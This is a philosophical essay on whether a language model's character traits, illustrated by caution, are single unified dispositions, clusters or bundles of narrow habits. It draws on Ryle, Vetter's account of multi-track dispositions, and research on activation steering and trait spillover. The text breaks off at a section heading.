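# Multi-track dispositions and whether a language model's character traits are unified or clustered

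## Dispositions, traits and what is inside a language model

A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way under certain conditions, as glass tends to break when something strikes it. Character traits such as honesty or caution are more complicated dispositions, because each shows itself in many situations and in many ways. People have long ascribed such traits to one another, and now also ascribe them to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next.

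Suppose users call a model cautious because it declines to help with dangerous activities, hedges uncertain claims, asks before deleting files when it controls a computer, and sends people with medical questions to a doctor. The model may have a single trait that produces all four behaviours, or it may have four traits that its developers trained separately, so that changing one would leave the others as they were. This matters to developers because they can train and test a model on only a sample of the situations it will encounter.

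### Dispositions and their bases

The condition that triggers a disposition is its stimulus, and the response that follows is its manifestation. A track is one pairing of a kind of stimulus with a kind of manifestation. In the cautious model, refusing a request for dangerous help is one track, and asking which files it may remove when told to tidy a folder is another. A disposition is single-track if one conditional statement ("if this happens, it will do that") adequately describes it, and multi-track otherwise. According to Ryle, a character trait shows itself in indefinitely many ways, which would make it a multi-track disposition.

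The count of four is open to question, because declining dangerous requests might divide further into declining requests about explosives, poisons and malicious software. "Cautious" could therefore name one disposition, four or several dozen. A disposition is narrow if it is confined to one track or a few similar ones, such as declining requests about explosives.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) observes that nothing about an object's actual behaviour seems necessary for it to have the dispositions it has. A glass that nobody ever strikes is still fragile, and a model that has never had access to a file system may still be prone to ask before deleting files. Circumstances can also stop an object from displaying a disposition. A glass wrapped in packing material will survive a blow, but on the common view, which some philosophers dispute, it is still fragile.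 An instruction to a model can act like the packing. If the operator writes "delete temporary files without asking", the model may stop asking, and start again when the operator removes the line. A test of behaviour under one set of instructions is therefore incomplete evidence about what a model is prone to do.

Most familiar dispositions have a categorical basis, which is the underlying structure causally responsible for the behavior. The basis of glass's fragility, for example, is its microstructure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a definition by Prior, Pargetter and Jackson, on which the basis is the property that, together with the stimulus, is causally sufficient for the manifestation or, if the disposition is probabilistic, for the relevant chance of it. Language models need the clause about chance because they usually pick each successive piece of text partly at random.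 A cautious model is therefore one that is likely to respond cautiously, and it may hedge its answer to a question on one occasion and answer the same question flatly on the next. The basis of a model's disposition is some feature of its trained weights.

### A trait as a pattern of behaviour

Researchers can study a model's traits without taking a view on their basis. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (Ward, Yang and colleagues, 2024), an early formal account of this kind, defines a trait purely by a model's inputs and outputs. It starts with a set of pairs, each consisting of a context (such as a question) and the model's response to it. A character trait measure is any function that gives such a set a score. For truthfulness, the score could be the percentage of questions that the model answers truthfully. The trait is the score, and a model exhibits it consistently to the extent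 that its scores over repeated samples of contexts and responses stay close to that value, as measured by the average squared deviation. A character is a collection of traits, with one score for each measure.

This account allows consistency to come in degrees and ties every trait to a particular range of inputs. Ward and colleagues showed why the range matters by filling the earlier part of a conversation with good or bad answers and then testing how the model continued. The harmfulness of GPT-4, then a leading model, hardly depended on the earlier answers, whereas an older model, davinci, was more harmful after a harmful exchange. But after a long run of untruthful answers, GPT-4 began to answer untruthfully too. These are old models and the tests were multiple-choice, a limitation that Ward and colleagues acknowledge, but in these tests the earlier conversation affected GPT-4's truthfulness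 more than its harmfulness.

The account deliberately leaves open whether the behaviours behind a score are related. Suppose a caution test contains 100 prompts, 25 for each of the four behaviours. One model responds cautiously to about half the prompts of each kind. Another declines every dangerous request and hedges every uncertain claim, but deletes files freely and never mentions a doctor. Both score about 50 per cent every time they take the test. By this measure they are equally cautious and equally consistent, although the difference between them matters to anyone giving a model access to their files.

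Later definitions also emphasise stability. *AI character is a big deal*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, defines character as "a set of stable behavioural dispositions" that shapes how an agent handles ethically significant situations. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) requires that a trait not only recur across tasks but also distinguish one agent from another. On that definition, a habit common to every model would not count as a trait, however stable it was.

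### Weights, activations and ways of changing a model

A language model is a large network of simple calculations. Its weights, often many billions of numbers, determine how strongly each part of the network influences the next. Training sets these weights. In the first stage, the model guesses the next word of a text, and the learning algorithm updates the weights that led to a wrong guess (*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, 2025). Developers then use post-training to turn this general predictor of text into an assistant, which shapes much of its manner. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, attributes a growing share of recent gains in capability to post-training and to extra computation at the time of use.

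Activations are the numbers the network computes while it processes a particular text. They change with every word, while the weights stay the same from one conversation to the next. In the glass example, the weights correspond to the glass's microstructure and the activations to the stresses in it when something strikes it.

At any given layer of the network the activations form a long list of numbers, which one can treat as a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries. An activation direction is a direction in this space along which some behaviour or concept varies. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, use one of the simplest ways to find such a direction. They collect examples in which the model shows a behaviour and examples in which it does not, record the activations for both, and subtract one average from the other:

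*w* = (average activation with the behaviour) − (average activation without it)

The resulting direction, *w*, points from "absent" towards "present". Researchers can use it as a gauge by measuring how far a new activation lies along it. They can also steer the model by adding a multiple of *w* to its activations as it runs, so that an activation *h* becomes *h* + α*w*. A positive α should strengthen the behaviour and a negative α should weaken it. The gauge alone is weak evidence that *w* helps cause the behaviour, because a direction may track a behaviour without playing any part in producing it. If steering changes the behaviour, there is reason to think *w* has a causal role.

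Steering does not change the weights, and its effect ends when the researcher stops adding the direction. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents this as a practical advantage, because a researcher can extract a direction for a trait from a plain-language description and then control the trait without retraining. However, a direction is evidence about a disposition's basis rather than the basis itself, because the weights produce the activations, and several quite different arrangements of weights might produce the same direction.

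Prompting does not alter the weights either. It changes the text that the model receives. Fine-tuning alters the weights by training an already trained model further on a smaller, chosen set of data. Its two main forms are supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, used both, along with prompting, on the same 24 traits. Their prompts either instructed the model to show a trait or gave eight examples of it. For supervised fine-tuning, they trained the model to reproduce 50 example answers that displayed the trait. For reinforcement learning, the model wrote its own answers, a second model scored each one for the trait, and training made the higher-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

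How much of a model's character lies in the weights and how much in the prompt depends partly on how character is defined. Forethought counts the system prompt (the standing instructions that an operator supplies) and any output filters as part of an AI's character. That definition suits a discussion of how deployed products affect society, but for questions about the basis of a trait it is clearer to treat the prompt as part of the stimulus. *EigenBench* (2025) provides a rough measurement of the two contributions. It combines five models with five prompts, four of which assign an outlook such as "utilitarian" or "taoist", and attributes 79 per cent of the variation in its scores for value alignment to the prompt and 21 per cent to the model. The split depends heavily on the choice of prompts, and five milder ones would presumably have left the models a larger share. Still, the result suggests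 that some differences between models persist when the instructions change. The effect of a prompt also depends on the weights, which determine how a model responds to an instruction to be taoist.

### Three separate questions

Discussions of whether a model's character "hangs together" often merge three questions, and evidence on one of them then passes for evidence on another.

Whether the tracks of one trait share a basis depends on what is inside a single model. To test this for caution, a researcher might find the direction for declining dangerous requests, steer against it, and check whether the model still stops for confirmation before deleting files. Vennemeyer and colleagues did something similar with sycophancy, the tendency to please the user at the expense of accuracy. They separated agreement with a user's false claim from flattery of the user, and found that they could raise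 or lower either one with little effect on the other. They concluded that "shared behavioral labels do not imply shared mechanisms", but acknowledged that the two behaviours may share some structure that their method would miss because it looks only for straight-line directions.

Researchers can also test whether distinct traits rise and fall together when someone trains or prompts a model. They raise one trait, such as caution, and measure what happens to others, such as honesty or helpfulness. A change in a trait that nobody targeted is called spillover. Hunter and colleagues measured spillover across all their traits and found that supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning produce different patterns, so a claim that two traits move together is incomplete without the training method. Traits can also move together without sharing a basis inside the model. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM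 Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) describes how reinforcement learning can amplify or suppress traits that the reward does not target, as training shifts probability from some answers to others. If the answers that score highly for accuracy also happen to recommend a doctor, training for accuracy will produce more referrals to doctors, even if the two behaviours are connected only by appearing in the same answers.

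The third question is whether models differ from one another along only a few dimensions. Researchers study this with factor analysis, which summarises the correlations among many measured behaviours with a small number of statistical dimensions, or factors. Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, tested 24 models on 904 scenarios and found that models which did well in one category of good conduct tended to do well in the others. Zhao and colleagues analysed records of 80 models at work and found six factors. Such results are compatible with almost any internal arrangement. A company that spends heavily on safety training may improve its model's refusals and its handling of files by entirely separate means, and the two will still correlate across models from different companies. Factor analysis also misses behaviour that does not vary across the sample. If every model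 declines requests about explosives, that behaviour cannot contribute to any factor, although it may be the models' firmest disposition.

The vocabulary adds to the confusion. Petrova and Burden call alignment a "unified construct", meaning that scores correlate across models, but they did not look for a common basis within any one model. Their classification also splits the caution in the example between honesty, which includes expressing appropriate uncertainty, and safety, which includes refusing dangerous requests and using tools safely.

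### Unified trait, clustered trait or bundle

The question about the cautious model has three possible answers. Its caution is a unified trait if all four tracks depend on one shared basis. For example, the weights might produce a single internal estimate of how much harm a response could cause, and the model's refusals, hedges, requests for confirmation and referrals to doctors might all depend on that estimate. Damage to whatever produces the estimate would then weaken all four behaviours at once.

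A trait is clustered if its tracks have partly separate bases but tend to occur and change together for some reason. One possible reason is that the people who graded answers for the training data rewarded all four behaviours. Another is that the model has learned to portray a persona, or character. Careful professionals in books and on websites tend to hedge, double-check and refer people elsewhere, so a model trained on such texts could acquire these habits together even though a separate mechanism produces each one. Unlike a coincidence, a cluster has a reason that we can state and use to predict which behaviours will change together.

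The remaining possibility is that the trait is a bundle of narrow dispositions that share only a name. In that case, "cautious" is a convenient label for four unrelated habits, and knowing that the model declines dangerous requests gives no reason to trust it with files.

A bundle is the easiest of these to rule out, since it would count heavily against a bundle if the four behaviours regularly changed together under many kinds of training. Telling a unified trait from a clustered one is harder, because in both cases the behaviours should usually rise and fall together. Researchers can distinguish the two only by intervening directly on one track's machinery. Suppose a researcher suppresses the model's refusals by altering its internals, without further training. If the model also stops asking before it deletes files, the two tracks probably have some basis in common. If it still asks, their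 bases are at least partly separate, even if every earlier round of training had changed both behaviours together.

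## Ryle's claim that a trait shows itself in indefinitely many ways

All three answers assume that caution has many tracks. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1949) made the classic case for thinking of character traits this way in *The Concept of Mind*. He argued against the view, which he traced to Descartes, that a mind is a hidden place whose private events cause a person's visible behavior. Ryle thought philosophers held this view partly because they misread words such as "vain", "clever" and "believes" as names for hidden events. He argued that these words describe what people are able or prone to do.

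### Simple and varied dispositions

Ryle starts with easy cases, dispositions he calls single-track because their exercises are nearly uniform. To call glass brittle is to say that it would shatter if struck or strained. A habitual smoker is prone to fill, light and draw on a pipe, except while eating, sleeping, lecturing or attending funerals.

A hard object resists deformation, but it also makes a sharp sound when struck, hurts anyone who bumps into it and causes a ball to bounce off it. Ryle thinks it would take an infinite series of conditionals to unpack the statement that an animal is gregarious. Most of the human dispositions that interest him have exercises that are "indefinitely heterogeneous". His example is the pride of the heroine of *Pride and Prejudice*. Jane Austen had to show what the heroine did, said, thought and felt in a thousand different situations, because no sentence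 of the form "she tends to do this whenever that happens" could convey her particular kind of pride.

Honesty is not among the examples Ryle gives here, and his index has no entry for it. His lists of words for qualities of mind do include "careful" and "prudent", which are close to "cautious". In his discussion of motives, he also mentions a hotel-keeper who drills himself in "probity" purely to increase his income. While guests are checking their bills, this man behaves just like a hotel-keeper who values honesty for its own sake. The two would differ only where cheating was profitable and nobody was likely to notice, which suggests why a description of a trait has to cover so many situations.

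In the fifth chapter of *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle restates the point as one about language. Some words for dispositions are determinate, or highly specific, while others are determinable, or generic, as "coloured" is in covering red, green and the rest. "Cigarette-smoker" is determinate because it tells us to expect roughly one sort of action, while "greedy" is determinable. Grammar often reflects the difference. We say that a baker bakes, but we have no verb "groce" for a grocer, who sells sugar, weighs tea or wraps butter. English also has no verb for exercising caution, so someone describing the cautious model has to say that it declined, hedged, asked or referred.

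Philosophers who overlook this variety expect every disposition to have one characteristic exercise, and when they cannot find it in public, they suppose it happens in private. Ryle compares them to someone who sees a solicitor draft wills, defend clients and witness signatures, and concludes that the real "solicitoring" must go on behind locked doors. Belief also shows itself in many ways. A skater may insist that the ice will hold, but if he keeps to the edge and calls his children away from the middle, he has doubts.

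### Why no list of conditionals is complete

Ryle gives no formal proof that a list of conditionals must always leave something out, but his cases suggest several reasons. One is that a determinable word such as "polite" does not specify in advance which acts exercise the trait. A polite man passes the salt, and he is also inclined to perform any number of similar courtesies, including some that nobody has yet had occasion to perform. Likewise, asking before deleting files became a way for a language model to be cautious only when models began to control computers, and nobody had to redefine "cautious" to recognise it.

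Each item on the list would also need exceptions. Someone who knows French will respond sensibly to a question in French, though perhaps not when asleep, drunk or in a panic, and may mistranslate a highly technical treatise. We would still say that they know French. Ryle regards the phrase "knows French" as vague, but no less useful for most purposes.

Ryle does offer a one-sentence summary of vanity. When a vain man boasts to a stranger, his boasting satisfies the rule that whenever he finds a chance to win admiration and envy, he does whatever he thinks will produce them. Although this rule has the form of a single conditional, its second half names no particular kind of action, and what the man *thinks* will win admiration depends on his beliefs, which are dispositions as varied as vanity itself. Alston (1971), in *Dispositions and Occurrences*, gives an example of this dependence. A man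 who believes that his boss is coming to dinner will buy some Scotch, provided that he wants to please his boss, knows that his boss likes Scotch and knows that he has none. This conditional covers only one belief, yet it mentions a desire and two pieces of knowledge, each of which would need its own list of conditionals. Alston accepts that a word could be purely dispositional even if no finite list of conditionals could analyse it.

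A rule like the one for vanity at least suggests what might tie the tracks of a trait together. Ryle comes closest to addressing this in discussing the belief that the ice is dangerously thin. The believer skates warily, shudders, warns other skaters and objects when someone says the ice is safe. According to Ryle, these "hang together on a common propositional hook", since the phrase "thin ice" would occur in a description of each. The corresponding hook for the cautious model would be harm, because declining, hedging, asking and referring are all ways of making harm less likely. This does offer an answer to what makes many tracks one trait, but it finds the unity in our description of the behaviour. Four unrelated mechanisms could produce four behaviours that all fit the description "makes harm less likely".

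### A licence to infer

Ryle compares a statement about someone's dispositions to a season ticket, because it entitles whoever has it to infer some facts about a person from others. If we know that John Doe knows French and has read a telegram in French, we can infer that he understood it. A dispositional statement helps us predict, explain and influence events, but it does not itself report an event, hidden or otherwise.

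Ryle therefore distinguishes two uses of "because". The glass broke because a stone hit it, and it broke because it was brittle. The first explanation gives a cause, while the second treats the breakage as an instance of a general statement about how the glass would behave. Explanations from character are of the second kind. A man passes the salt because he is polite, but his politeness does not explain why he passed it at that moment. The cause was that he heard his neighbour ask for it, or saw him looking around the table for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle* disputes the common reading that Ryle reduced the mind to behaviour, on the ground that he held none of the main doctrines now associated with philosophical behaviourism.

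Attributing a trait lets us infer one behaviour from another only if the behaviours do in fact go together. Ryle thought that a "modest assemblage of heterogeneous performances" was generally enough to establish this. To decide whether a soldier hit the bull's eye by luck or skill, we look at his other shots, whether he checks his breathing before he fires, and the advice he gives his neighbour about the wind. With people, we can rely on long experience of which performances accompany one another. Nobody has comparable experience of language models, so we can infer much less from a small sample of a model's behaviour.

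### The objection that something must explain the pattern

Suppose two glasses stand untouched in a cupboard, and only one would break if it fell. Realists about dispositions hold that some present difference between the glasses must account for this. David Armstrong, whom Place (1999) counts among Ryle's critics, took the same view of mental dispositions. He held that to have a disposition is to be in an underlying state that is responsible for the behaviour, and that an account that gives only conditionals about what a person would do leaves out what makes them true. This objection seems stronger for a varied trait than for a simple one, because it would be a coincidence if hundreds of different responses kept occurring in the same person for no reason.

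Ryle's likely reply is in his fifth chapter, where he imagines opponents who think an inference needs something hidden to carry it, as a train needs rails. He asks how they know the rails exist. If their only evidence is that we can make the ordinary inference, they have inferred the rails from its success, and that further inference would need rails of its own, and so on without end. The hidden thing would also have no practical use, since it would entitle us only to make predictions we already make. The essay *Re-Introducing The Concept of Mind* illustrates Ryle's attitude with a bank statement. The balance expresses what the bank is disposed to do, such as honour payments up to a certain amount. How the bank keeps track of this is a "wires and pulleys" question, of interest to technicians.

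The regress is a good argument against a hidden cause whose only evidence is the pattern it is supposed to explain. It is much weaker when investigators can examine the cause separately. Ryle discusses the link between bacteria and disease, and he rejects an unobservable bond between the two but does not object to the bacteria, which can be seen under a microscope. Investigators can also examine the microstructure of glass and the weights and activations of a language model.

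Alston's paper offers a way to keep what is right on both sides by separating the analysis of a concept from the nature of the state it applies to. Even if "cautious" means only that its bearer would act in certain ways in certain situations, the state of being cautious may have other features, including internal events. Alston argues that Ryle moved from the claim about concepts to the claim about states without justification. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers still debate whether there could be "bare" dispositions, which have no basis. This possibility hardly arises for a language model, because the weights, input and sampling settings together fix the probability of every response. But a trait that has a basis in the weights may have more than one.

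### Vetter's test for a single-track disposition

Ryle relied on examples and never said exactly when a conditional describes a disposition adequately. Vetter (2013), in *Multi-track dispositions*, supplies a test. Take a disposition *D* and a conditional of the form "if *x* underwent stimulus *S*, *x* would give manifestation *M*". The conditional characterises *D* adequately on its own only if it meets two conditions:

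1. Every object that has *D* would, other things being equal, give *M* if it underwent *S*.
2. Whenever an object that has *D* manifests it, the object gives *M*, and it has undergone *S* at that time or earlier.

A disposition is multi-track if no single conditional both holds for everything that has the disposition and covers all its manifestations. The phrase "other things being equal" excludes cases of interference, such as packing material around a glass, or a sorcerer who would make the glass sturdy at the moment of impact.

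Vetter applies the test to fragility. A fragile thing may break when a spoon hits it, it falls on the floor, a soprano sings at it or the temperature around it changes. Someone who wants to describe fragility with a single conditional can pick one of these stimuli or combine them.

Suppose they pick one and propose "if a hammer hit *x*, *x* would break". This may well be true of all fragile things, so it meets the first condition, but it fails the second. When a fragile glass falls on the floor and breaks, no hammer has hit it, so its breaking would not count as a manifestation of fragility.

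They could instead define "stressed" to cover every stimulus that can ever make a fragile thing break, and propose "if *x* were stressed, *x* would break". This would include all the right breakages, but the conditional is false of many fragile things. A fragile vase carried into a colder room has been stressed, by this definition, but does not break. Nothing interfered with it, as packing material might have done. It stayed intact because it never underwent the kind of stimulus that would break that particular vase.

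The same point follows from the standard account of such conditionals, due to the philosopher David Lewis. On that account "if *A* happened, *C* would happen" is true when *C* holds in all the closest possible situations in which *A* holds, meaning roughly those that differ least from the actual one. If *A* combines several alternatives, *A*₁ to *A*ₙ, this inference is therefore invalid:

If *A*₁ happened, *C* would happen. Therefore, if *A*₁ or *A*₂ or … *A*ₙ happened, *C* would happen.

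In the closest situation where one of the alternatives occurs, *A*₂ may occur without *C*. In Vetter's example, the owners of a vase know that a blow would break it, so they take more care to protect it from blows than from changes of temperature. A harmless change of temperature may therefore be a smaller departure from what actually happens than a blow would be.

### The vase that breaks at 5 newtons

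Vetter argues that even the disposition to break when struck, which is more specific than fragility and has only one kind of stimulus, is not single-track, because blows vary in force. She imagines a vase called Ming that breaks under a blow of 5 newtons or more and survives anything weaker. (A newton is about the weight of a small apple.) If someone taps Ming with a force of 2 newtons, it does not break, so "if something struck *x*, *x* would break" is false of a vase that has the disposition. If the conditional specifies a blow of exactly 8.35 newtons, it excludes nearly every genuine manifestation.

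A minimum force looks more promising. What counts as fragile varies with context, so Vetter fixes a context in which the word applies to vases that need a blow of somewhere between 0.1 and 10 newtons to break them. She adds two more vases, Meissen, which breaks at 1 newton, and Amphora, which is slightly sturdier than Ming. All three count as fragile. She then tries different minimum forces in the conditional "if *x* received a blow of at least this force, *x* would break":

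| Minimum force | What goes wrong | Condition that fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 newtons | Ming survives a blow of 2 newtons | 1 |
| 10 newtons | Ming breaks under a blow of 8 newtons, but this does not count as a manifestation | 2 |
| 5 newtons | Amphora survives a blow of exactly 5 newtons | 1 |
| 5 newtons | Meissen breaks under a blow of 2 newtons, but this does not count as a manifestation | 2 |

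Replacing the minimum with a maximum or a range does not solve the problem. Vetter concludes that any disposition whose stimulus comes in degrees has infinitely many tracks. This applies to brittleness, which Ryle used as a model of a single-track disposition. It also applies to solubility, since one can immerse a thing in more or less water for a longer or shorter time, and to irascibility, since provocations can be mild or severe. The only exceptions are contrived dispositions, such as the disposition to break under a blow of exactly 8.35 newtons.

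### Degrees of danger

The test also applies to the cautious model. Suppose a panel rates the danger of requests from 0 to 10. It gives a 2 to a question about which household cleaners give off fumes when mixed, and a 9 to a request for bomb-making instructions. The model declines requests rated 5 or higher and answers the rest.

"If someone made a request with any danger in it, the model would decline" is false, because the model answers the question about cleaners. "If someone made a request rated exactly 8, the model would decline" is true, but it leaves out a refusal at level 6, which also exercises caution. "If someone made a request rated at least 5, the model would decline" is true of this model and covers all its cautious refusals. Vetter says the same of Ming and a minimum of 5 newtons. This conditional fails only as an account of the disposition that cautious models share, because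 a second model may decline from level 1 and a third only from level 6.

So far, the argument from quantity applies to a trait that several models share and leaves open whether one model's tendency to refuse is single-track. It probably is not, because real models respond partly at random and rarely have sharp thresholds. Suppose the model declines 40 per cent of requests at level 4, 70 per cent at level 5 and 95 per cent at level 8. "At level 5 or above it would probably decline" is then true, but it leaves out the many refusals at level 4. If we lower the minimum to 4, the conditional becomes false, because the model usually answers at that level. An accurate description would need a separate probability for each level of danger.

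The argument from variety applies to a single model. If we describe its caution as declining dangerous requests, we leave out the hedging, the questions about files and the referrals to doctors. If we say instead that it would take precautions whenever any harm was possible, the conditional is false, because a cautious model may explain how to treat a blister without mentioning a doctor. Caution is also harder to capture than fragility, because a fragile thing always shows its fragility by breaking, whereas the model's caution varies in its responses as well as its stimuli.

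### Many conditionals and one trait

In *On linking dispositions and conditionals*, Manley and Wasserman (2008) list several difficulties for accounts that rely on a single conditional. One is that dispositions allow comparison. One glass can be more fragile than another, but a conditional is simply true or false. Their proposal, as Vetter summarises it, instead links each disposition to an infinite set of conditionals, each describing one completely specific situation. An object is more fragile than another if more of these conditionals are true of it, and it counts as fragile if a suitable proportion are true, with the context determining what proportion is suitable. In an earlier paper, *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?*, Vetter (2011) argued that the descriptions of these situations must be maximally specific for the proposal to work.

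The proposal allows a model to be cautious even if one oddly worded request gets past its refusals, since a single failure hardly changes the proportion. It also fits the way developers already score models, by the share of test prompts that produce the desired response. But it has the same weakness as those scores, because it counts the conditionals and ignores how they are grouped. The evenly cautious model and the one that deleted files freely had the same score on the caution test. If the same proportions held across all possible situations, the two would be equally cautious on this account.

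Ryle and Vetter together make a strong case that traits such as caution are multi-track, but having many tracks does not count for or against unity. By Vetter's argument, the fragility of an ordinary glass has infinitely many tracks, and the glass's microstructure underlies them all. Vetter also warns that a property is not complex merely because its description is. If a model whose caution was unified and a model whose caution was a bundle responded with the same probabilities in every situation, the same conditionals would be true of both, so listing more conditionals would not help distinguish them.

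## One disposition with many tracks, or many narrow dispositions

A common assumption about dispositions leads from many conditionals to many dispositions. Vetter sets out the reasoning in order to resist it:

1. Conditionals give the nature of a disposition.
2. A multi-track disposition needs many conditionals, usually infinitely many.
3. Simple building blocks are more fundamental than the compounds they make up.
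4. So single-track dispositions are more fundamental than multi-track ones, and they do the explaining.

One thing is more fundamental than another if the other depends on it, as a wall depends on its bricks. On this argument, fragility depends on narrower dispositions, such as the disposition to break under a blow of exactly 8.35 newtons. A model's caution would likewise depend on equally specific dispositions, such as a tendency to decline a request for a particular poison phrased in a particular way.

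The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Carnap, Ryle and Quine among those who held, roughly, that anything with a disposition must satisfy a matching conditional. This is weaker than the claim that conditionals give a disposition's nature, because a conditional could be true of every fragile thing without stating what fragility is. *The Dispositionalist Conception of Laws* (Bird 2005) comes closer to the stronger claim, which the argument needs. It characterises a disposition by its stimulus and manifestation, so that elasticity, for example, is a matter of how a thing stretches under tension.

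### Two versions of the argument

Vetter distinguishes an austere and a liberal way of accepting the conclusion. On the austere version, which she tentatively attributes to the philosopher Brian Ellis, only single-track dispositions exist, and "fragile" is an umbrella term for a great many of them. On the liberal version, which she attributes to Alexander Bird, fragility also exists, but the single-track dispositions are more fundamental.

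An austere philosopher can still agree that glasses are fragile. Friend and Kimpton-Nye, in *Dispositions and Powers* (2023), distinguish the properties that figure in our descriptions from the properties in the world that make those descriptions true. Thousands of narrow tendencies could then make "This model is cautious" true without any further property of caution. A liberal philosopher would say that the model has this further property too. Both would expect the same behaviour from the model, since they agree about its narrow dispositions.

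Vetter (2020), in *Replies*, rejects the comparison between narrow dispositions and shades of a colour, which might have made the large number of dispositions more manageable by treating them as specific versions of a general one, as crimson and scarlet are of red. Nothing can be crimson and scarlet all over at the same time, but a glass can be prone to break at 8 newtons and also at 9. Vetter points out that a thing with a general disposition must have all, or at least very many, of the specific ones, so each fragile glass would have infinitely many dispositions at once.

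Even if the argument were sound, it would not show that caution is a bundle of narrow dispositions, because it ranks dispositions without settling whether the narrow ones share an underlying basis. The argument matters most for properties that may have no underlying basis, such as the charge of an electron, and Ellis and Bird are chiefly interested in such properties.

Narrow dispositions also probably don't explain more than broad ones. Friend and Kimpton-Nye repeat an old complaint that calling a medicine soporific hardly explains why it makes people drowsy, because "soporific" just means that it does. Narrow dispositions seem more vulnerable to this complaint. Saying that a model declined to explain pipe bombs because it is prone to decline requests about pipe bombs adds almost nothing to saying that it declined. Saying that it declined because it is cautious at least connects the refusal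 with what the model might do about files.

### Why many conditionals need not mean many dispositions

Vetter's reply to the argument begins with "grue" and "bleen", two colour words invented by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Roughly, a thing is grue if it is green and someone observes it before a certain time, or if it is blue and nobody observes it before then. "Bleen" swaps the colours. Someone who grew up with these words could define "green" as "grue if observed before that time, and bleen otherwise". This definition has two clauses, but green is no more complicated than grue. A complex description is evidence of a complex property only if the description gives the property's nature. So unless we already accept that conditionals say what fragility is, the infinitely many conditionals true of a fragile glass don't show that fragility is complex.

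Vetter draws her alternative to that assumption from dictionary definitions. The *Oxford English Dictionary* defines "fragile" as liable to break and "soluble" as capable of being dissolved, and neither definition mentions a stimulus. She proposes that a thing is fragile if and only if it can break easily. On this view, all fragile things share one possibility, and the many conditionals follow from it.

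Treating fragility as the possibility of breaking avoids the difficulty of combining different stimuli in one conditional. A single harmless change of temperature can falsify "if the vase were stressed, it would break", but "the vase can break" requires only that it break in some relevant situation, whatever the cause and however many pieces result.

Bird objected that "easily" cannot mean "in situations close to the actual one", because a glass might have been so well protected since its manufacture that it would not break in any such situation, although it is still fragile. Vetter replies that we should instead hold the glass's own features fixed, vary its surroundings as widely as possible, and consider the proportion of situations in which it breaks. The protection is absent in most of these situations. "Fragile" then works rather like "tall". People of different heights can be tall,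 because context sets a threshold and each person's own height determines whether they pass it.

This account is attractive for fragility but suits character traits less well, because it relies on a disposition's manifestations being more alike than its stimuli. Fragility always manifests as breaking, but a cautious model may decline, hedge, ask or refer. Saying that the model "can easily decline, hedge, ask or refer" doesn't capture caution, because this is also true of a model that only ever hedges. A possibility with several alternatives needs only one of them. Saying that the model can easily act cautiously gives us a single manifestation again, but it uses the word we wanted to explain.

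A further reply comes from physics. Coulomb's law gives the force *F* between two particles with charges *Q* and *q* at a distance *r*, where ε is a constant:

*F* = ε*Qq*/*r*²

If narrow dispositions were fundamental, physics would have to begin with facts such as how strongly one electron repels another at exactly 5.3 × 10⁻¹¹ metres, with a separate fact for every other distance. Vetter objects that it would then be a mystery why all these forces fit one formula. It is more natural to treat charge as the basic disposition and derive the particular forces from the general law. *Potentiality Chapter 2 (Vetter)*, a Metaphysics of Entanglement handout on her 2015 book, also records her argument from economy, that one fundamental disposition is preferable to infinitely many accounting for the same forces.

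Mass is an even better precedent for a varied trait, because its manifestations differ in kind. *Cognitive Abilities as Macroscopic Dispositional Properties* describes this example from the philosopher D. H. Mellor. A body of mass *m* accelerates at *f*/*m* when a force *f* acts on it. It also attracts another body of mass *m*′ at a distance *r* with a force proportional to *mm*′/*r*². Accelerating and attracting are quite different behaviors, but the same quantity, *m*, appears in both formulas.

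This reply gives some support to unity along a single scale. If a model's chance of refusing a request rises smoothly with the request's danger, one sensitivity to danger would explain the pattern better than a separate disposition for each level of danger. But this doesn't unify refusal with hedging or referring people to doctors unless some quantity, such as estimated harm, affects all three, as *m* appears in both formulas for mass. There is no established law of caution from which to identify such a quantity.

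The replies also leave a role for conditionals. In her 2015 book, Vetter put a conditional inside the manifestation of properties such as charge, which dispose a particle to exert a certain force *if* it is at a certain distance. In *Replies* she doubts that this was right, and she admits that she has no full solution to a problem Bird raised about it. Still, the replies seem to support the claim that a disposition with infinitely many tracks can be a single disposition, though they give no reason to think that any particular trait is one.

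### When are two dispositions tracks of one?

In *Vetter on Multi-Track Dispositions* (2025), Sungho Choi objects that Vetter never addresses when two apparently unrelated dispositions are tracks of a single disposition. He considers this omission devastating for her discussion.

Vetter's test for a single-track disposition is whether one conditional covers all of its manifestations, so we can use the test only if we already know which events are manifestations of that disposition. Suppose we call a model "chemicolic" if it is cautious about chemistry and fond of semicolons. No single conditional covers both habits, so being chemicolic would count as a multi-track disposition, even though few people would regard it as one trait.

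A similar gap appears in applied ontology, the field that builds formal vocabularies for databases. *The Identity of Dispositions* (Barton, Grenier and colleagues, 2018) treats a magnet's magnetism as a compound disposition whose parts are a disposition to attract another magnet when unlike poles approach and a disposition to repel it when like poles approach. It counts two compound dispositions as identical if and only if they have the same parts. We can use this criterion to tell whether two compounds are the same, but it doesn't explain why attraction and repulsion make a better compound than a language model's caution about chemistry and its frequent use of semicolons.

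Choi's objection is weaker against Vetter's claims about fragility than against any extension of them to character. Everyone agrees that a glass manifests its fragility whether it breaks in a fall or under a hammer, but people often disagree about whether a behavior manifests a particular trait. If a model refuses to discuss the history of chemical weapons, some users will call it cautious and others will think it has misunderstood the question.

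Two tracks might belong to the same disposition because they share a basis, serve the same purpose, or strengthen and weaken together. It might also be enough that evidence about one is evidence about the other.

### A shared basis

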